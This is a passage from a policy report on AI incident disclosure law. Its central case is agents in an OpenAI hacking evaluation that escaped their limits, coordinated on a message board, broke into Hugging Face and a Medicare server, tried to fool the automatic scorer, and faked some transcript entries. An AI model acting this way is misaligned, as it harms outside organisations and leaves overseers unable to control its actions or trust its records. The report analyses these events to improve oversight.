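OpenAI also gave access to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at the company between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

The scale of the agents' cooperation became clear only through independent investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

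The investigators also revised the explanation of the agents' motive. OpenAI first said that the models were so fixed on solving a cybersecurity test that they broke into Hugging Face for the solutions, and Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in late July. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. They wrongly expected the automatic scorer to also check how they had obtained the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool it, though some still hoped to find solutions. The difference matters for prevention because a developer could keep answers from its agents by storing them more securely, but agents that set out to deceive the scorer are attacking the developer's means of judging them.

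METR also established that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained fake entries, all small and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. In July, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether the agents had hidden anything, although a legal duty to report might have depended on it.

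OpenAI set the limits of METR's review. The two organizations agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the damage and the quality of the company's response. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check its claims. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's account on the questions most likely to embarrass it.

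OpenAI could also remove any non-public information other than the general terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in METR's private report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where METR notes it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR acknowledges that its evidence was limited. For the first two visits, its team worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a broader search. METR says the return visits substantially deepened its understanding. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing, but it could have refused. There was still far too much material for three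 people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

The second concerns independence. METR writes that it was aware its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator that needs an invitation for its next case has this problem even if nobody pressures it.

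A fuller inquiry would also examine whether training had caused the behaviour and whether the company's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and argues that narrower investigations can give the public basic facts sooner. Its own investigation took four weeks from agreement to publication.

### Good and bad reasons for delay

Containment is the most obvious reason to delay disclosure. A company under attack needs its security staff to stop it, and an early announcement could tell other attackers about unfixed flaws. But OpenAI went public on 21 July, well before it had contained the incident, by describing the event in general terms and giving the technical details only to the companies that had to act on them. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found one more version that it still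 had to shut down. In the Medicare case, the breach was almost two months old when OpenAI found it, so there was no attack left to contain.

Uncertainty about the facts is a better argument. The first account of the agents' motive was incomplete, and a company that publishes quickly will sometimes have to correct itself. A review of billions of runs must also turn up many events that look alarming but aren't. Albanese named three other Australian sites that OpenAI's agents might have interacted with, and Marles later described those visits as "entirely normal". If a developer reported every such visit, officials would have to sort through many useless warnings.

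Even so, the people affected can often act on very little. Hugging Face told its users to replace their access tokens before it knew who had attacked it. Services Australia needed to know which server had a flaw, and its staff confirmed the problem four days after first reading the e-mail. Albanese also qualified what he told the public, saying that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports. Kwon has accepted the point, telling the inquiry "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

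To reconcile speed with accuracy, Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would get in the way of the response, a company should send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the event. They would relax the deadline for the full report in many cases, including ones like the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern after that attack, issuing a short statement in July and a long report in August.

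Telling victims first is a good reason to delay publication, because the owner of a vulnerable system needs time to repair it before the public learns of the problem. This reason justifies most of the two weeks between OpenAI's e-mail and Albanese's announcement. The documents released in November show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. But the need to tell victims first cannot excuse the four weeks before the e-mail, because the victim did not yet know about the breach.

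OpenAI says it now notifies affected organisations immediately, even if it does not yet understand what happened. When another of its agents hacked a New South Wales government system, the company alerted the state within 48 hours. Kwon attributed the speed to real-time monitoring during tests, which sounds an alarm if models use the internet in ways they should not. He told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, because it had been trying to invent a standard for its own voluntary reports and would prefer "clear expectations".

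## Which disclosures does the law now require?

Three American states and the European Union have written into law some of the "clear expectations" that Kwon asked for. Only one of the state laws, California's SB 53, was in force during the incidents of summer 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York will enforce its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act from 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day but gives developers until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

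The state laws share most of their wording. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes them as apparently "an intentionally coordinated set". Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, argues that they amount to a national standard, because developers will offer the same models in those states and everywhere else.

### Who has to disclose

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar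 year.

The definition depends on how much computing power was used in training, so it can cover a model that the company never releases. The research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack would qualify if its training used enough.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large ones. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and then concealed an incident would break the law without risking those fines.

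The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies more widely. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue test. It states the duties broadly, and a Code of Practice published in 2025 gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused.

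| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones | As in California | As in California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk |
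| What only an authority gets | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | As in California | As in California | Incident reports; fuller framework and model reports |
| Which authority | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; for incidents, also the attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
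| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

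### What the public gets

In all three states, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using models internally. None of the laws sets a standard for these practices. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer with weak safeguards could therefore comply by describing them truthfully.

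New York's wording is slightly more demanding. California requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The difference could matter because many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded relied on phrases such as "as appropriate".

A large developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In 2025, xAI deleted named danger levels from its draft framework. A large developer that deleted such levels from its published framework today would have to explain the change publicly.

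Developers must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day they release it. Much of the required content is basic, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. A large developer in California can no longer release a new frontier model weeks before publishing any safety results, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

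The laws require the report only when a company releases a model, and they do not count internal use as release. A company could use a model in its own research for a year without publishing anything about it, though its framework would have to explain in general how it manages the risks of internal use.

The states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Milgrom's argument for voluntary disclosure depends on a rule of this kind. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The California Legislature reports that its members added this exemption during negotiations.

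### What only the authorities get

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are normally due every three months. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing the state, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to the change. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns.

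The duty covers "any assessment", so a developer that does less assessment will have less to send. Arnold and Llerena warn that tying a reporting duty to risk assessments rewards companies for skipping them or doing them badly, unless the law also sets minimum standards for the assessments. The framework rules help a little, because a developer must say how it assesses internal use and can be fined if it doesn't do what it described.

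Incident reports are short. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws. Legislators and the governor will receive an annual summary with the names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

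California and Illinois expressly allow their authorities to forward incident reports to the federal government, but give no such permission for the internal-use summaries. New York allows both. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing, because federal agencies are the most likely to need information about unreleased models for national security. A summary describing a worrying advance in automated AI research might stay in a state emergency office whose staff could not act on it.

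SB 53's incident-reporting sections require a developer to tell the state and, in an emergency, the police or another suitable authority, but not the organisation whose computers its model entered. Even if the law had covered the Medicare breach, the developer could have complied by reporting it to California without telling Services Australia.

The regulator receives more information under the European arrangement than under the American states' laws, while the public receives less. A developer that follows the Code of Practice sends the AI Office its framework and a detailed report on each model, and publishes summaries only where these would help to assess or reduce the risk. In the American states, developers disclose mainly through published documents. The state can learn more than the public about internal use and incidents, but for an ordinary release it receives roughly the same information.

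### How quickly, and at what cost

New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that one has happened. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's terms, which gave companies 15 days and applied only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders secured the stricter terms in late negotiations, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

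California's reporting period starts later and lasts longer than New York's, so a report can be due several weeks later there. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the breach had been reportable, New York's 72 hours would have ended by 15 August and California's 15 days by 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, so it would have missed both deadlines.

The "reasonable belief" test also stops a company from delaying the deadline by keeping its investigation open. New York sets the deadline at 72 hours from a determination "or" from a reasonable belief, so a developer might claim that it could wait for the determination. Illinois mentions only the reasonable belief. None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's, which was the difficulty when an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in May.

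The 24-hour rule for imminent danger covers only events that already meet the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" and could soon kill or badly hurt someone. Loss of control of a model meets that definition only after it has caused death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and was about to cause a fatal accident, the rule, read literally, would not require a warning beforehand unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. A court might well reject that reading, but the developer could argue for it from the text.

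Only the state attorney general can sue for the fines. California's legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. California's fine is so small that a developer might rather pay it than reveal something seriously damaging, although being caught would hurt its reputation and invite further investigation.

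The state duties may not last in their present form. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. All three states also let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of their own if the state has approved it as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that included independent audits.

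### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The answer depends on whether the attack was a critical safety incident, which the three states define in the same words. Only California's law applied in July. The definition has four categories:

| Category | What happened in July | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), causing death or bodily injury | No reported injury | No |
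| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | A cyberattack without human direction, but with limited damage | No |
| Developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Agents escaped their limits, but no reported injury | No |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed | Unclear |

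These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's agents arguably did two of these, but the damage was far below the threshold, so Arnold and Llerena conclude that only the deception category could apply.

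The attack must meet several conditions to fall into that category. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since they had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the public facts did not show whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve the task, without trying to hide anything.

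The condition about testing is easier, and Arnold and Llerena consider it arguably met. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it was designed to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would deceive OpenAI. As far as they knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company.

Showing "materially increased catastrophic risk" is the hardest part. The attack proved that agents could find an unknown flaw, reach the internet and break into a company without being told to. But most improvements in AI make models more capable of causing harm, and legislators cannot have meant to treat every improvement as an incident. Arnold and Llerena also think this attack, which did limited damage, is far from one that kills dozens of people.

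A company could honestly decide that it had nothing to report even though each of the three conditions was more likely met than not. In a hypothetical case, if a lawyer gave each condition a 60% chance of being met, and the chances were independent, the probability that all three were met would be about 22%.

The outside investigators' August findings bear directly on these conditions. The fake entries in the transcripts and the agents' efforts to fool the automatic scorer make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. However, Greenblatt thought the agents had rarely tried to deceive humans, and a lawyer could dispute whether fooling a scorer subverts a developer's "controls or monitoring".

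If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days to report it ended on 4 August, but the investigators did not publish those findings until 26 August. OpenAI had the transcripts all along and could have looked for fake entries sooner. But a developer whose duty to report depends on what it finds has a reason not to look closely, at least until the deadline has passed.

Arnold and Llerena argue that this reverses the purpose of incident reporting. A government asks for reports to learn whether a model deceived anyone and whether the public is in more danger, but under these laws the developer has to report only once it knows both. Their criticism is persuasive for the deception category, because the developer makes the first judgement, in private, about the events that are hardest to judge.

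California would have learned little from a required report beyond what was on OpenAI's website. OpenAI's statement of 21 July already gave roughly the information requested on the state's form. The form has no questions about earlier warnings, how hard the test environment was to escape, or what OpenAI had told the agents to do. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, but does not have to.

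Even if a developer decides not to report an incident, members of the public can submit it to the state, which may review it. Hugging Face could have done so, although until 20 July it could not have said whose model was responsible. SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law and tell the attorney general. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, so the protection does not cover them.

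OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the attack fell outside the European rules. The Code of Practice requires developers to make a first report of serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if nobody is injured. OpenAI could still have pointed out that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and that the main model was a prototype it never meant to release. That defence is weaker if GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale in Europe.

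### The defence of a narrow definition

According to the California Legislature's analysis, legislators adopted the narrow definition, a higher revenue threshold and the lower maximum fine to address opponents' concerns. A trade association for Silicon Valley employers still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so a bill with a wider definition might not have become law.

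There are also good practical arguments for a test based on injury. It is easy to apply, because a company can usually tell whether somebody has died. Companies would find it much harder to judge whether a model's behaviour was "concerning" or "unexpected", and one facing a fine might report everything to be safe. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million looked alarming, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, and California's emergency office has to review every report from developers. Many would resemble the visits to Australian websites that Marles called "entirely normal", and the office could overlook a serious report among them.

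A narrow definition also reduces the work of reporting. The form is short, but engineers must first establish what happened and lawyers must approve the wording, often while they are also trying to contain the incident.

Arnold and Llerena argue that if a law requires reports only of massive damage or loss of life, the government will learn only what it already knows. This is slightly overstated, because officials might know that a power station had failed but not that an AI model had caused the failure. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI system had attacked it, but still could not tell whose system it was. A report could identify the cause, but only after the disaster had happened.

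The warning about a flood of reports applies to some wider definitions more than others. A rule that covered every odd transcript would overwhelm the state, but extending the present definition to stolen model weights, or to a model breaking into another organisation's computers, would add far fewer cases. Outsiders know of only a handful of break-ins by models in 2026, and even if developers had concealed ten times as many, a small office could read the reports. Under the present definition, a developer does not have to report the theft of even the most dangerous model's weights as a critical safety incident unless somebody is hurt.

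Arnold and Llerena argue that if a report is only a few sentences long, the law can use a broader definition and require one in many more cases, keeping the narrow categories for duties that demand more work. This answers the objection about burden reasonably well, but not the objection about the office's capacity, because someone still has to read even a short report and decide whether to act on it.

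### What older laws add

Some American laws with no provisions on frontier AI can require a developer to disclose an incident. Reuters describes several, each of which applies only when the incident involves a particular kind of victim or harm.

Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. They must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. The rule does not cover developers whose shares are not publicly traded. Because it is meant to protect investors, it may also miss breaches that mostly harm other people. An attack that cost a listed technology company 0.01% of its revenue might not be material to its shareholders, even if it were the most important AI safety event of the year.

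All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and some federal laws do the same for industries such as healthcare and finance. The frontier AI laws do not require companies to notify the people affected. But the breach notification laws apply only to certain types of data, so an agent that read only program files and system settings could reveal a great deal about how dangerous a model is without triggering any of them.

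Under consumer protection law, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for unfair or deceptive practices, such as concealing known security weaknesses or making false claims about its safeguards. The threat of a case gives developers a reason to be accurate, but the law sets no deadline for disclosure, and the commission has less basis for a case against a company that has made few claims. The Justice Department could also bring criminal charges if a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. A prosecution might eventually reveal what happened, but long after a warning would have been useful.

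These laws leave a gap for alarming behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone. According to Reuters, a company that finds such behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or special rule for its industry. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight.

What happened at OpenAI in May falls largely within that gap. Its agents were already escaping their limits about seven weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. No leak of personal data has been reported, and nobody was injured. SB 53 would have required an incident report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI and shown a material increase in catastrophic risk. The managers responsible for incidents did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. OpenAI might have included the events in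 its next quarterly summary of internal-use risks, if it had assessed them and thought them worth including. That summary would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, possibly after the attack.

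## Should reports be due at release, at fixed dates or after an event?

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to, and no law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone outside the company. A law could require a report when a developer releases a model, on a fixed date, or after a specified kind of event. All three would make disclosure automatic, but they would have had very different results in this case.

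| Trigger | Report due | Compared with the start of the attack on 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the model | Never, for the research prototype | – |
| End of each quarter | 30 June | 11 days before |
| End of each quarter, with a month for writing | 31 July | 20 days after |
| 72 hours after staff saw the agents online | 29 May | 43 days before |

The quarterly dates apply only if OpenAI would have thought the escape worth including. The date in the last row applies only if the law covers escapes in which nobody is hurt and treats the team's knowledge as the company's.

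### Reports at release

Release is a convenient time to require a report. Developers already test a model and write a system card before a launch, so a law can add to what the card must cover. Launches are public, so anyone can see when a report is missing, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers also need the results then, because they are about to start relying on the model.

However, careful work is hard in the weeks before a launch because companies are in a hurry to release. If a missing report can hold up the launch, staff will be under heavy pressure to finish it, whatever the quality. Safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help, and if they still miss the deadline, the launch is delayed. A company could avoid this by using the model only internally, and the public would then know even less about it.

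Reports due at release also come too late for some of the worst risks. Before its release, a model may have written code for its successor, broken into another company's systems or been stolen by a spy. Tying the main safety duties to release may encourage staff and officials to think that a model is harmless until then.

Requiring the report before internal use begins would get it out before the model could do harm, but would make the rush to finish it worse. Training and internal use overlap, so the deadline would often be unclear, and companies would resist describing products they had not announced. A milder change would give companies a month after release to publish the report. Staff could then finish it without delaying the launch, but customers would use the model for a month without seeing the results. It seems better to keep the basic test results due at release and put the slower,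 more thorough assessments on another schedule.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let a developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons send its report to the Commerce Department and delay publication until the model goes to other customers.

### Reports at fixed dates

Reports due at fixed dates cover both released and unreleased models, and their deadlines don't depend on launch dates. Arnold and Llerena note that evaluators such as METR favour periodic reports because they save time and remove the incentive to rush before a launch. A missing report is also easy to notice.

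The disadvantage of fixed dates is that they delay disclosure. If problems arise evenly through the year, a quarterly report discloses them after about six weeks on average and a half-yearly one after three months, plus the time it takes to write the report. The delay has some benefit for developers, who have longer to decide what to include and are less likely to reveal an upcoming product.

The safe interval between reports depends on how fast models improve. Between reports, outsiders have to judge newer models by the results for older ones. This is reasonable if progress is gradual and the safeguards have a margin, for example if they would also work for any model the company might plausibly train in the next six months. If AI systems speed up AI research, the same margin will run out sooner, and reports will have to come more often.

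Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed different schedules. Both wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, after he ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the letters in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*. In its letter of 15 October, Anthropic proposed requiring a risk report at least every six months, covering internal models if they are substantially more capable than the public ones. In its letter of 20 October, OpenAI proposed a yearly independent audit of whether a company is following its own rules and the law, and technical checks whenever serious risks appear during training, testing or internal use.

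Anthropic's own policy already allows no more than six months between reports, so the rule would require little more of Anthropic on timing, though it could require much more of its rivals. OpenAI's checks could catch a sudden danger months earlier than a half-yearly report would, but only if somebody recognises the danger as serious. Anthropic's proposal has a similar but smaller weakness, because somebody has to decide whether an internal model is "substantially" ahead. If the developer decides, it regains some of the discretion that the fixed date removed.

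### Reports after an event

An event trigger can produce a warning within hours, but only if somebody notices the event, realises that it falls within the definition, and tells the people who file reports. On-call staff at OpenAI saw an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, so a 72-hour deadline might have made no difference that day.

When reports are due only after an event, regulators also struggle to tell whether a developer has failed to report. They know when a quarterly report is late, but if no incident report arrives, there may have been no incident, or the developer may have missed it or hidden it. A law could reduce this problem by making developers confirm at fixed dates that they have nothing to report. Senate bill S. 5601 comes close to this for companies that sell AI to the Pentagon. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), contractors would have to report known or suspected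 incidents such as espionage, theft or sabotage when they bid, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk.

The FRONTIER Act keeps the state laws' four categories of critical safety incident, but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, unauthorised access to a model's weights and "loss of control". The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, and the escapes in May might too. But the bill does not define loss of control, and a developer could argue that it had never lost control of agents it could switch off.

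Another House bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, lists more kinds of event. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that it would cover attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, stolen weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful ones. Because the list includes discoveries about what a model can do, a worrying test result would start a seven-day reporting deadline even if the developer never released the model.

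Arnold and Llerena would choose which events must be reported by how much they would change the government's or the public's view of the risk. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose safety or security failures. This suits the purpose of reporting well, but "unexpected" is a poor legal test because only the developer knows what it expected. Arnold and Llerena also want a regulator to be able to revise the list, since an event that is alarming one year may be well understood the next. The regulator could use that power to turn the general aim into a list of specific events.

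### The incentive not to look

A developer that must report any problem it finds may look less hard for problems. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to search its old logs for break-ins. The search costs 1 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a problem, and finding it early saves 10. The search saves 2 on average, so it is worthwhile. But if the developer must report whatever it finds, and a report costs it 8 in legal fees, investigations and bad press, the average cost of searching rises by 1.6 to 2.6. That is more than the average saving, so the developer does better not to search.

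A serious argument for discretion is that developers have more reason to look for problems if they can fix them quietly. But the people whose systems the model entered may then never find out, and other developers may repeat the mistake.

Developers do not always act on this incentive. OpenAI searched its old runs, but by then the attack on Hugging Face was public, and refusing to search would also have looked bad. A developer with no public incident is under less pressure to search.

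Arnold and Llerena want one remedy, a minimum standard for risk assessments. The FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Such rules can make a developer run a test, but it is harder to make the developer run it thoroughly. Two teams can run the same test of hacking ability and get different results because one spent longer drawing out what the model could do.

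The FRONTIER Act also takes its "reasonable belief" test from the Illinois and New York laws. Under this test, a company could not ignore evidence it already had, but it would not have to collect more.

A law can also require reports from someone who has less to lose from bad news than the developer does. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill in Congress that would require outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed assessors, who would send each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company could not ask for changes after reading the final version, but it might still influence the drafts.

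The remaining remedies lower the cost of reporting. In the example above, if a report cost 3 instead of 8, the average cost of searching would fall to 1.6 and the search would be worthwhile again. The AI Incident Reporting Act would spread out the work by letting developers file a first report and add to it as they learn more. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that the government gets the information without punishing whoever found the problem.

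The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version of this. The yearly report to Congress would be anonymous and aggregated, but the Commerce Department would know who had sent each incident report. That protects developers from embarrassment more than from penalties, which could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues, or $30 million for a report 30 days late. Fines that large give developers a strong reason to report incidents they know about, but no reason to look for them.

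### How aviation handles the same problem

American aviation combines three kinds of reporting. Part of the system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

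An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, of any accident or listed serious incident. The list includes in-flight fires, mid-air collisions and flight control failures, whether or not anyone is hurt. The operator must file a written report within ten days of an accident, but for a listed incident only if the board asks for one. A pilot can usually tell at once whether a listed incident has happened, whereas deciding whether a model's deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk takes far more judgement.

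Smaller mistakes go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had started a similar programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to its database. It receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others.

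The protection from penalties is limited. The FAA may not use a report against the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can record the violation and will waive the penalty only if the mistake was inadvertent, the person filed a report within ten days, and the FAA has not found that person in violation during the previous five years.

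Airlines also collect data from ordinary flights. Software checks the recordings for signs of trouble, such as an approach that was too fast or too steep, and many airlines pool the results, without names, in a national programme that began in 2007. Participation is voluntary in the United States. Once an airline has joined, nobody has to notice a problem or choose to report it, so this method largely avoids the incentive not to look.

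The compulsory list would transfer to AI fairly easily. A regulator could name events that engineers can recognise, such as a model reaching the internet from a test that should be offline, using stolen credentials, or entering another organisation's computers. The two-stage report would transfer too.

Confidential reporting is harder to copy from aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft on the same routes, so a report without names could have come from any of them. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a report that agents had built their own message board during a hacking test would identify the company to anyone who followed the industry. It might also identify the team, since few people would have known about the incident.

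AI developers also compete on the capabilities that their reports would reveal. A developer that reports an agent finding an unknown software flaw by itself shows rivals how capable its next model may be, whereas an airline that reports a bad landing reveals nothing its rivals can sell. Airlines also have more to gain from one another's reports because they fly the same types of aircraft. AI developers build different models, though they may run them on the same vulnerable software.

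Pilots trust NASA because it cannot punish them, but the American AI proposals mostly send reports to governments that can punish developers. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive incident reports and also sue over violations. California's attorney general already sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A separate body could collect confidential reports and pass on only the technical lessons. But full immunity would be a mistake, because a company could then file a report to protect itself after acting recklessly. Aviation's exceptions for accidents and deliberate violations would be worth copying.

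A channel for reports from individuals might still be useful. The OpenAI employees who saw agents breaking their limits in May had more direct knowledge than the managers responsible for incidents, and a confidential report from one of them could have reached a regulator weeks before the attack. The channel could not promise anonymity, so it would have to rely on a ban on retaliation. California's advisers want to extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees.

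Routine data may be the most useful part of the aviation model for AI. Developers could routinely send a regulator counts of blocked attempts to reach the internet, monitoring alerts, and alerts that no human had reviewed. A sudden rise would prompt questions before anyone had declared an incident. But aviation has had decades to agree on what counts as an unsafe landing approach, and AI developers have no common definition of an alert. Until they agree on one, a company with a sensitive monitor will look worse than a company with a poor monitor because it will report more alerts.

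### What the current proposals would require

Most of the proposals before Congress and California combine several triggers. A dash in the table means that the accounts of a proposal don't mention that trigger.

| Proposal | At release | At fixed dates | After an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Public report on each new model | Summary of internal-use risks every three months; outside assessment of the largest developers at least every six months | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
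| AI Incident Reporting Act | – | – | Seven days |
| S. 5601 | – | With each bid for a contract, then every 90 days | 72 hours for acute national security risks |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Public report on each new model | Regular outside reviews | Developers report major incidents; evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's letter to California | – | Risk report at least every six months | More kinds of incident |
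| OpenAI's letter to California | – | Yearly audit | More kinds of incident; technical checks when serious risks appear |
| California's official recommendations | – | – | More kinds of incident, within 48 hours |

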